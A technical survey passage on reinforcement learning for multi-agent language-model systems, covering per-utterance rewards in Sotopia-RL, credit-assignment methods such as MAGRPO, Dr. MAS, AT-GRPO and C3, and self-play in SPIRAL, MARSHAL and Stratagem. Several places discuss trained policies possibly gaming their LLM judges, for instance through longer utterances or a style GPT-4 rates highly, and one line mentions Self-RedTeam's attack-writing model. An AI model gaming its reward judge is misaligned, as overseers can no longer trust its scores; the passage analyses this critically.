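A conversation is harder to score than a story because its result depends on a series of remarks. In the Sotopia environment, two agents act out a social situation, each with a private goal, and GPT-4o then scores both on seven dimensions. In an example given to human raters, Donovan persuades Noah to watch a comedy by offering to buy him a bubble tea. Donovan gets 9 out of 10 for achieving his goal, 3 on a scale from −5 to 5 for improving the relationship, and −1 on the same scale for his finances.

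*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi et al., 2025) turns such scores into a reward for each utterance. GPT-4o rereads the finished conversation and gives each utterance a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. That weight is multiplied by the score for the whole conversation to get the utterance's reward. If the goal score is 8 and three utterances have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, their rewards are 8, 4 and 0. The weights need not add up to 1, since two utterances can both be essential.

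GPT-4o repeats this for the relationship and for knowledge, meaning how much the agent found out. The method rescales the three rewards to a common range and averages them. A remark such as "How was your trip?" may not help with the goal but still earn a reward for the relationship.

These rewards depend on how the conversation ended, which nobody knows while it is still going on. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict an utterance's reward from the conversation so far, and that model supplied the reward during GRPO. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had first learned to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. On 14 difficult situations, the different ways of dividing the score gave these results:

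| Training | Goal score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the full score | 5.61 |
| One utterance gets the full score | 6.64 |
| Shares add up to 1 | 6.74 |
| Independent shares | 7.21 |
| Independent shares, three dimensions | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the conversation's full score, as basic GRPO would, made the agent worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. The final method's result also fell from 7.81 to 6.69 when GPT-4o had to score each utterance without seeing what came next.

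The case for the extra dimensions is weaker. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the goal score given by GPT-4o by 0.60, but the score given by human raters, who judged 28 conversations per method, rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. The average utterance also grew from 52 words to 77. Yu and colleagues present the length as a sign of richer conversation, but GPT-4o may also score long utterances more favorably than people do. Across the full set of 90 situations, the score for keeping secrets, which was not part of the reward, fell from −0.06 to −0.61 on a scale where 0 is perfect and −10 is the worst.

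The goal score is also sensitive to which dimensions are combined and how they are weighted. Doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30, although the main text says that the choice of weights has little effect.

Yu and colleagues argue that the agent did not exploit its judge, since it beat the imitation-only version with five different conversation partners and five different judges. These results rule out a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but neither they nor the human ratings rule out one that works on language models generally.

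Later methods also score each utterance, but in different ways. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SocialRL* that Sotopia-RL trains on one utterance at a time and so neglects how early remarks affect later ones. After every turn, their judge writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, and the utterance's score for each quality is the share of those criteria it meets. With the same seven-billion-parameter model, agents trained this way achieved their goals 52.3% of the time on average across four partners, compared with 48.6% for Sotopia-RL and 42.3% without training.

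### Relative and absolute scores

Judges often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give each a mark, especially when all the attempts are decent and the marks bunch together. *ArenaRL* (2026) therefore has a judge compare attempts in pairs, as in a tournament. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses a knockout and converts each attempt's final rank into a reward:

$r_i = 1 - \mathrm{rank}_i/(N-1)$

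The best of $N$ attempts has rank 0. Five attempts therefore earn 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, whether they are five excellent holiday plans or five useless ones. This matters less for a single update, since GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway. But the average reward is always 0.5, so it can't show whether the policy is improving.

The same is true of the games above. SpyRL's rewards for writers always sum to zero. In CoMAS, the solver's and critic's rewards always sum to 1, which keeps the average reward near 0.5, although Xue and colleagues present that steady average as a sign of stable training.

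A win rate can even rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose two copies of a model answer the same questions. A copy wins if it alone is right, and otherwise the two share the point. If the first is right with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, independently of each other, the first copy's win rate is

$W = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}[pq + (1-p)(1-q)] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$

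The win rate between two copies of a model depends only on the difference in their accuracy. If both answer 60% of questions correctly, each has a win rate of 50%. If training then lowers the first copy's accuracy to 50% and the second's to 20%, the first copy's win rate rises to 65%, although it answers fewer questions correctly than before. If both had improved to 90%, the win rate would have stayed at 50%.

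Keeping the opponent fixed solves this problem, because $q$ no longer changes and the win rate rises only if $p$ does. SpyRL's 81.3% win rate is measured this way, against the untrained model. It shows that the stories improved by GPT-4o's judgment, but not how good they are.

Absolute scores also depend on the test conditions. With the same judge, the agent trained with Sotopia-RL scored 7.75 for achieving its goals when its partner was the imitation-only model and 6.38 when its partner was DeepSeek-V3. As with the *CoSER* test, only scores from the same set-up are comparable.

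## Turning a joint outcome into an update for each agent

When several agents produce a result together, it is hard to tell from a single score how much each one contributed. Credit assignment means deciding which agent, turn or token deserves the reward. *Sotopia-RL* uses a judge that rereads the conversation to make that decision. The methods below mostly make it by comparing rollouts.

### One policy or several

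Developers first have to decide whether the agents will share weights. PettingLLMs, an open-source framework for training teams of language models, offers three options. All the agents can run on one model and differ only in their prompts, each role can have its own adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a common model), or each role can have its own complete model. A separate policy can specialise in its role, but it doesn't learn from the other roles' experience as a shared policy does.

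Whether separate policies or a shared policy works better depends on the task. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B as a programmer and a tester. Separate policies averaged 16.8% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 14.4% for a shared policy. On the mathematics test OlympiadBench, where both roles have to reason about the same problem, the shared policy scored 39.6% and separate policies scored 35.2%.

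Separate policies can become very specialised. On a route-planning task, a trained pair succeeded 96% of the time, but only 6% after the researchers swapped their roles. Agents trained alone succeeded 16% of the time when put together.

Separate policies can also differ in size. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a search team in which a verifier with seven billion weights directed two agents with three billion each. The team performed about as well as a team of three larger models and cost 41.8% less to run.

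### Which tokens the update trains

An agent's context mixes its own writing with instructions, tool results and messages from others. Only its own tokens should be trained. Leaving out clipping, agent $k$'s update increases

$J_k = \sum_{t \in T_k} A_t \log \pi_k(y_t \mid x_t)$

where $T_k$ is the set of positions at which agent $k$ wrote a token, $y_t$ is that token, $x_t$ is everything in its context up to that point, and $A_t$ is the advantage. In practice, the training software multiplies each token's contribution by a mask, which is 1 for the agent's own tokens and 0 for everything else.

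Suppose the miller writes that flour costs five coins a sack, and the baker buys ten sacks and has a good month. The baker's update reinforces the decision to buy, given that message. Without the mask, it would also train the baker to write the miller's message. If the two share a policy, that policy is trained on the message too, but as the miller's output, using the miller's advantage.

### MAGRPO: one return for the whole team

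The simplest way to assign credit is to give every agent the team's result. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called MAGRPO. The team attempts a task $G$ times. At each turn $t$, the return $R_t^{(g)}$ is the sum of the team's rewards from that turn to the end of attempt $g$, and every agent receives the advantage

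$A_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_t^{(j)}$

In MAGRPO, a message in the third turn gets no credit for a reward that arrived in the first. Unlike GRPO, MAGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, use clipping, or penalize drift from the original model.

In one experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote Python programs together without seeing each other's work. One wrote a helper function and the other the main function. Before training, the programs passed 42.5% of the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Training raised this to 61.6%, or 68.4% when the agents also got an error report and a second try. A single seven-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems reached 65.6%.

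The agents did better on problems that divide naturally into two functions, passing 71.2% of the tests in one turn and 75.0% with error reports, compared with 66.7% for the trained single model. A shared return was evidently enough for two agents to learn a useful division of labour.

The team's return on a summarising task also rose, from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum. This is weaker evidence of quality, because the reward measured only the two summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of linking words.

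### When one average covers different roles

Sharing a baseline causes problems when agents have different typical rewards. Suppose a baker's two attempts earn 0.9 and 0.7, while a courier's earn 0.3 and 0.1 because deliveries are harder. The mean of all four rewards is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage, all rewards pooled | Advantage within the role |
|---|---|---|---|
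| Baker, better | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Baker, worse | 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Courier, better | 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Courier, worse | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |

The pooled calculation reinforces the baker's worse attempt and discourages the courier's better one. Normalising within each role corrects both errors, because it compares the baker's attempts with the baker's mean of 0.8 and the courier's with the courier's mean of 0.2. SPIRAL's separate baseline for each seat in a game serves the same purpose.

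The same problem can arise even if the whole team receives one reward, because some agents act more often in rollouts that fail. Suppose a search team attempts a question five times and succeeds four times. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.5 and the failure −2. If the search agent acted once in each success and four times in the failure, its eight actions have an average advantage of −0.75, and the update mostly discourages what it wrote.

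Dr. MAS gives each agent its own baseline and scale:

$A_{i,k} = (R_i - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$

Here $R_i$ is the team's reward in rollout $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all of agent $k$'s actions. In the example, the search agent's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Its actions in the successful rollouts get +1 and those in the failed rollout get −1, so the average is zero.

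Feng and colleagues also show that a common baseline can make some updates much too large. Apart from a correction they expect to be small, the average squared size of agent $k$'s update is proportional to

$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the whole group. For the search agent this is about 2.1, and normalising by agent brings it down to 1. If every agent acts exactly once per rollout and they all share one reward, the two sets of statistics are identical and Dr. MAS is the same as GRPO.

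On mathematics, Dr. MAS beat GRPO by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points in four comparisons. On search, it averaged 40.0% and GRPO 34.7%, but most of that gap comes from one comparison, in which the team trained with GRPO stopped calling its search agent and scored 28.0%, while the team trained with Dr. MAS scored 43.8%. Dr. MAS led by 1.1 to 2.4 points in the other three. The method is most useful for protecting against occasional training failures.

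### AT-GRPO: comparing actions at the same turn

A separate baseline for each agent still compares actions taken in different situations. Four rollouts may begin with the same prompt, but by the second turn each contains different code, test results and messages. A tester that finds no bugs in a good program may score higher than one that does excellent work on a bad program.

AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS*, compares replies to exactly the same prompt. Whenever an agent has to act, the policy writes four candidate replies. The environment scores each one, and GRPO's formula turns the four scores into advantages. The system then carries out the best reply, and the next agent does the same from the resulting state. An agent's reward at turn $t$ is

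$r_{i,t} = \alpha r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{i,t}^{\text{local}}$

where $\alpha$ was 1 in the experiments. For the programmer and tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The programmer's local reward is its own program's pass rate, and the tester's is the pass rate of a correct program on the tests it wrote.

The benefit of this grouping varied widely. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a team of Qwen3-8B agents succeeded 16% of the time before training, 30% after ordinary GRPO and 96% to 98% after AT-GRPO. On route planning, ordinary GRPO reached 96% and AT-GRPO reached 93% to 96%. On the CodeContests programming test, ordinary GRPO lowered the team's score from 17.6% to 10.3%, while AT-GRPO raised it slightly to 18.1%.

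AT-GRPO depends on scoring each action immediately. A baker that buys flour today and profits from it next week would score lower than one that buys nothing, unless the designers wrote a local reward that accounts for the later profit. The system also continues only from the best-scoring candidate, so it collects no data on what would have followed the others.

### How the result changes without an agent

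Another way to measure an agent's contribution is to compare the team's reward with what the team would have earned without that agent. Suppose the baker alone would earn 0.4, the courier alone 0.2, and the two together 1. Removing the baker lowers the team's reward by 0.8, and removing the courier lowers it by 0.6. These credits add up to 1.4, more than the team earned, because both agents get full credit for the extra 0.4 they can earn only together.

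The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble:

$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$

$N$ is the full team of $n$ agents, and $v(S)$ is the reward that a subset $S$ would earn. The baker adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its Shapley credit is the average, 0.6. The courier adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.4. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains that Shapley credits always sum to the total outcome, equal contributors get equal credit, and an agent that makes no difference gets none.

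Calculating exact Shapley values for ten agents requires the reward of all 1,024 subsets of those agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore approximates the values by removing one worker at a time. A worker's credit is the team's reward minus its reward with that worker masked out, and the planner that assigns the work gets a share of its workers' positive credits. Each agent's full reward also includes the team's success and the validity of its own tool calls. With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best team trained without individual credit. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% is an average that includes comparisons with weaker methods.

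Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply the idea to a pair in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is

$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$

where $R_{\text{solo}}$ is the Solver's reward when it answers without help. If the Solver is right either way, the Thinker gets nothing. Compared with a shared reward, this improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, they ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5.

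Li and colleagues argue that shared rewards encourage free-riding, but one of their theorems suggests that subtracting the Solver's solo reward has a narrower benefit. The subtraction leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, though it can reduce the noise if the solo reward is a good baseline.

### C3: replacing one message

Removing an agent also changes what the others read. An agent that normally receives a plan gets an empty message instead, and its poor response may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the value of the plan. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra rollouts do not remove this error.

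Their method, C3, replaces a message with another that the same agent might have written, and then reruns everything that follows. If $Q_j$ is the average final reward after alternative $j$, and each alternative has the same number of reruns, the advantage is

$A_j = Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} Q_k$

where $n$ is the number of alternatives. Suppose a planner writes two plans and its partner attempts four solutions from each. If three solutions succeed with the first plan and one with the second, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the plans get advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The partner's four solutions to the first plan form a group of their own. Each success there gets +0.33 and the failure gets −1.

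Chen and colleagues trained a pair of Qwen3-4B agents with this two-by-four arrangement, which requires ten messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate rollouts. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the pair scored 82.8% on MATH-500, while a pair trained with MAGRPO scored 74.5%. With longer answers, C3 raised the starting model's average on four benchmarks by only 2.3 points, and MAPPO, which trains a network to predict rewards, raised it by 1.2.

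C3 requires a record of everything that could affect the rest of the rollout, including memory, tool results and the choice of who acts next. If the environment is a program with a database, restoring a saved copy of the database would meet this requirement. A live website generally cannot be restored this way.

The method also works less well in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for each team's opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the final reward, so there was little credit to measure.

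### Preference-batched GRPO: comparing similar users

Normalisation can also go wrong when one agent serves many kinds of user. Suppose four conversations with the same user score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Their standard deviation is about 0.007, so GRPO gives the best conversation an advantage of +1.41 for scoring 0.01 above the mean. That difference may be noise from the judge.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PB-GRPO*, keep each user's own mean but estimate the scale from a larger set of similar users:

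$A_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i} - \mu_q}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$

Here $r_{q,i}$ is the score of conversation $i$ from opening prompt $q$, and $\mu_q$ is the mean score for that prompt. The scale $\sigma_k$ is the typical distance between a score and its prompt's mean, calculated across users with the same hidden preference, such as wanting sympathy instead of advice. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\sigma_k$ is 0.1, a score 0.01 above its prompt's mean gets an advantage of only +0.1.

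The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 128 simulated users with 32 hidden preferences, using the same number of rollouts as GRPO. In conversations with 100 new users, the model trained with their method satisfied the hidden preference 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.6% for GRPO and 38.5% for REINFORCE++, which normalises across the whole batch. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and judged the conversations, so it is unclear whether people would notice the improvement. The experiment also doesn't establish that grouping by preference matters. A version that kept each prompt's mean but pooled the scale across all users would test that.

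### What better credit costs

For a team of three agents that each act once, with eight attempts at a task, the costs work out roughly as follows:

| Method | Full rollouts | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO or Dr. MAS | 8 | None |
| AT-GRPO, eight candidates per agent | Equivalent of 8 | 24 scores instead of 8 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 8 | Up to 24 runs with one agent missing |
| Exact Shapley values | 8 | 48 runs with one or two agents missing |
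| C3, four alternatives per message, four reruns each | 1 | 48 runs from the changed message onwards |

The extra work is more worthwhile when the other agents add more noise to the reward. If a team's reward is the sum of $n$ independent and equally variable contributions, one from each agent, then one agent's actions account for only $1/n$ of the variation in its reward, or a tenth in a team of ten. Updates based on the shared reward still point in the right direction on average, but a larger team needs more rollouts to average out the noise.

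One team reward is often enough for two or three agents working on a short task, especially if each acts the same number of times. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, MAGRPO and C3 both scored 93.4%. Li and colleagues found that a shared reward stayed competitive where the Solver could already answer many questions alone. If some agents act much more often than others, normalising by agent is sensible because it requires no extra rollouts. Reruns make more sense when they need little compute and one early message can decide the outcome.

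### Long episodes, slow agents and old data

Long episodes make a single score much less informative. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Basic GRPO would give every turn in an episode the same advantage. Zhang's survey found 56 methods centred on credit assignment for language models, only four of them for multiple agents.

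Commercial systems can use far more agents than these experiments did. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), the company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. Rerunning the rest of such an episode for every message would be impractical.

When some rollouts are slow, developers must choose between waiting for them and training on old data. Suppose eight rollouts run on separate machines, and seven finish in ten minutes while the last takes an hour. If the update waits for all eight, the machines are busy only 27% of the time. If it goes ahead without the last rollout, that rollout's data will be out of date when it arrives, because the policy will have changed. Discarding it would bias training towards tasks and behaviours that finish quickly.

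GRPO partly corrects for old data by using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the agent wrote it. The ratio is 1 when the data are fresh (*ProAS*, 2026). If the token's probability has risen from 10% to 15%, the ratio is 1.5. With clipping at 1.2, a positive advantage then no longer pushes that probability up. MAGRPO has no such ratio, so it depends more on fresh rollouts.

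The ratio covers only the agent's own tokens. In a team, the other agents' messages may also come from older policies, so training on an old rollout can teach the baker to respond to an outdated version of the miller.

*DecArena* (2026) keeps its data current by working in rounds, 20 by default. In each round, it saves a snapshot of the policy, uses it to run eight complete team episodes for each task, and then updates the policy. The drawback is that each round has to wait for its slowest episode.

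## Competition: learning by playing against copies

Teammates who share a reward have to divide the credit for it, but in a two-player game with a winner and a loser, each player has its own reward. Such a game is zero-sum, meaning the two rewards always add up to zero, so if one player earns +1, the other earns −1.

A zero-sum game supplies both a verifier and an opponent. The program that runs the game determines who won, so nobody has to write an answer key or rely on a judge. If one model plays both sides, its opponent improves as it does, which keeps the games at a useful difficulty. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model against itself and tested it at three points against the version from 16 training steps earlier. It won between 50% and 53% of the games each time.

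Self-RedTeam applies the same idea to safety training. One model learns both to write attacks that draw out harmful answers and to resist those attacks.

### One hand of Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, one of SPIRAL's three games, is about the smallest game that allows bluffing. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. A player can check (bet nothing) or bet one more chip. If a player bets, the other can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

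Suppose the program deals the jack to the first player and the queen to the second. It sends the model a text with the first player's role and card and the moves so far, and the model writes some reasoning and a move. A jack always loses if the players compare cards, so the model bluffs by betting. The program then prompts the same model as the second player, with a text showing the queen and the bet but not the jack.

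Folding would cost the second player one chip. Calling would win two chips if the first player has the jack and lose two if it has the king. If $p$ is the probability of the jack, calling earns on average

$2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$

which is better than −1 whenever $p$ is above 0.25. The model decides that a bluff is unlikely and folds. If the game ends there (in SPIRAL it can continue over several deals), the first player's reward is +1 and the second player's is −1.

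The update makes everything the model wrote as the first player more likely, including the bluff, and everything it wrote as the second player less likely, including the fold. After many such games, the model bluffs more often as the first player and calls more often as the second. Improvement by either player changes what the other has to learn. When the second player calls more often, bluffing with a jack becomes less profitable, so the first player has to bluff more selectively.

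### A separate baseline for each player

The other two games in SPIRAL are noughts and crosses and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. In most games, one seat has an advantage. By the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player was winning 62.4% of the model's games against itself, so its average reward was about +0.25 and the second player's about −0.25. A single baseline for both players would not correct for this advantage, because their rewards always average zero.

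SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and player $p$. After a game with reward $R_p$, it calculates

$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$

where $\alpha$ is 0.95. Suppose the poker baselines were −0.20 for the first player and +0.20 for the second. After the successful bluff, they become −0.14 and +0.14, so the advantages are +1.14 and −1.14. If the second player had won instead, both advantages would have been smaller, at about 0.76 in size, because a win from the favoured seat is less surprising. The baselines do not change the direction of the average update, but they remove some of the noise.

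Without separate baselines, that noise ruined training. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it replied with only a move such as "bet". The paper reports this collapse after about 200 steps in one place and within 100 in another. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With separate baselines, responses stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

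### What SPIRAL gained

Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-weight model that had not yet been taught to follow instructions. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each, or about 25 hours on eight H100 processors. Although the training data contained no mathematics problems, the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5. This increase is the source of the paper's headline gain of "up to 10%". Three repeated runs gave similar results.

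Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the average to 43.4, which was most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach habits that also help in mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, since the model could have learned to split mathematics problems into cases before it played poker.

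### Would other training have worked as well?

The paper compares self-play with several other ways of training the same model:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against Mistral Small 3 | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
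| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| Mathematics, then self-play | 47.9 |

The poker runs against fixed opponents show that training does not always improve reasoning. The model that trained against Gemini went from winning no games at step 16 to winning 62.5% at step 384, yet its reasoning was no better than the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) provides similar evidence from logic puzzles. Rewarding a model only for the format of its answers left its average on eight other tests almost unchanged, at 49.36 compared with 49.39, and random rewards lowered it to 48.06.

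Much of SPIRAL's gain may come from bringing out abilities the base model already had. At the start of training, the average game lasted 1.69 moves. Noughts and crosses takes at least five moves to win, and a hand of Kuhn poker takes at least two, so many games probably ended because the model made an invalid move. After training, the model won 59.5% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model with no game training.

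Models that had already been through such tuning also gained much less on the reasoning tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points and a distilled DeepSeek model by 1.4. Octothinker-8B-Base gained 8.0 points even though it started at 25.8, above Llama's 23.9, so the smaller gains were not just due to having less room to improve. Self-play added 10.5 points to the untrained Qwen model but only 1.9 after it had trained on mathematics, which suggests that self-play and mathematics training mostly improve the same abilities.

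Li and colleagues, who developed GAMESMITH, tested more closely what the games themselves contribute. Qwen3-4B-Base had reached an average of 60.6 by imitating a larger model's play of SPIRAL's games, but it reached 60.8 by imitating the same amount of that model's text on ordinary reasoning problems. When it imitated game moves without the reasoning behind them, it scored 28.8, far below the untrained model. The written reasoning evidently mattered more than whether it came from a game.

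Self-play on SPIRAL's games then added between 0.2 and 1.9 points, depending on the model. Mistral-Nemo's average fell from 43.1 to 42.9 after both imitation and self-play on these games.

This kind of transfer doesn't require competition, either. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with no opponent and no mathematics. The share of problems it solved within 32 attempts on OlymMATH-Hard, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 16% to 36%. Transfer from games to other reasoning seems real, but other reasoning exercises could probably have produced most of SPIRAL's ten-point gain. Self-play itself seems to account for closer to one or two points.

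### MARSHAL: games for agents that will work together

SPIRAL tested its models working alone, but practice with other players might help most when models work in a group. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a cooperative game. It trained Qwen3-4B, already tuned for reasoning, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and have to infer from a limited number of hints which card to play. Each correctly played card earns both players +1.

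Like MAGRPO, MARSHAL scores each turn by the total reward from then on. It subtracts the average of all such totals for the same player:

$A_k^{p,i} = R_k^{p,i} - \mathrm{mean}(R^p)$

Here $R_k^{p,i}$ is player $p$'s total reward from turn $k$ onwards in game $i$. The average combines early and late turns. If a player earns +1 on each of three turns, the totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the advantages are +1, 0 and −1 even though all three moves were equally good. This adds noise to the updates but does not bias them on average. MAGRPO avoids this noise by comparing totals at the same turn.

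As in SPIRAL, keeping separate averages for each player mattered most when the players' rewards differed. The agent trained only on Kuhn poker scored 63.9 going first and 62.1 going second in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game it had never played. Without separate averages, those scores fell to 35.7 and 21.5. Removing the separate averages had little effect on the agent trained only on Hanabi, where both players get the same reward.

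Yuan and colleagues then tested their models on seven mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, both alone and in two existing multi-agent systems. In MAD, agents debate opposing answers, while in AutoGen they work together.

| Average score | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debating in MAD | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Cooperating in AutoGen | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

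MARSHAL did slightly worse than SPIRAL when each model worked alone but better in both groups, as expected if it had learned something about working with others. An analysis of failures in MAD also suggests this. Problems between agents, such as ignoring what another agent had said, fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors and similar faults fell by about 7%. The largest benchmark gains are less impressive than they sound, since the ten-point rise on AIME, a mathematics competition, was three more correct answers out of 30.

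The paper also argues that competitive games prepare agents for debate and cooperative games for teamwork, but the evidence for this is mixed. The agents trained only on noughts and crosses or only on Kuhn poker did better in MAD than the one trained only on Hanabi, but in AutoGen the poker and Hanabi agents had the same average, 81.5.

### Stratagem: rewarding reasoning that might transfer

Winning doesn't show whether the reasoning behind a move would be useful elsewhere. Knowing that a king beats a queen helps only at cards, whereas listing the possible cases and comparing their expected values can also help in mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, try to favour the second kind of reasoning. They use SPIRAL's games and baselines, but GPT-4 also reads a sample of the games and changes their advantages:

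$A_{\text{mod}} = \varphi A_{\text{game}} + \beta\psi$

The score $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The score $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.2.

Suppose a player wins with an advantage of +1, and GPT-4 scores its reasoning 0.5 for $\varphi$ and 1 for $\psi$. The new advantage is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If a player loses with an advantage of −1 and scores 0 for $\varphi$ and 1 for $\psi$, its new advantage is +0.2, so the update reinforces its play in a game it lost.

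Reasoning that improves during a game always earns a bonus through $\psi$. A high $\varphi$ adds no bonus for abstract reasoning but preserves the full credit for a win and the full penalty for a loss. The model therefore learns more from games with abstract reasoning, but $\varphi$ does not directly make such reasoning more likely.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, Stratagem raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20% and on AMC-23, another mathematics competition, from 50% to 60%. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, rose ten points to 77.9%. Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its published code, and it scored only 45% on AMC-23, below the untrained model. AMC-23 has 40 problems, so the differences on it amount to a few answers. On Minerva Math, the SPIRAL rerun scored 42.3%, slightly above Stratagem's 41.5%.

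Removing $\psi$ lowered the score on eight of nine benchmarks, with two fewer problems solved on AIME and three fewer on AMC-23. The researchers did not test $\varphi$ separately.

Stratagem adds about $100 in fees per training run and loses some of the advantage of using a game as the verifier, because a policy could learn to write in whatever style GPT-4 rates as abstract. Human raters gave Stratagem's reasoning 4.06 for abstraction on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 for SPIRAL and 2.48 for the untrained model. This makes it less likely that only GPT-4 would rate the style as abstract, although abstract language isn't necessarily useful reasoning.

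### How self-play can go in circles

Training against the latest copy relies on a policy that beats that copy also beating the earlier ones. This fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the first copy always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each copy beats the previous one in every game, but three rounds of training have produced no progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that any symmetric zero-sum game can be split into two parts. In one part, each player has a fixed level of skill and the more skilled player wins, so ordinary self-play works. In the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, doing better against some opponents means doing worse against others. Most games contain some of both.

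Training against all past copies, a method called fictitious play, reduces the problem. If one past copy plays rock and another plays paper, the best reply to an even mixture of them is paper, which scores +0.5 on average, while scissors scores 0. If paper becomes common enough in the history, scissors becomes the best reply. In two-player zero-sum games, the overall frequencies of the moves approach an equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors is a third each. However, the latest copy may still play only one move, so a developer who keeps only that copy can lose the benefit.

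### What an equilibrium guarantees

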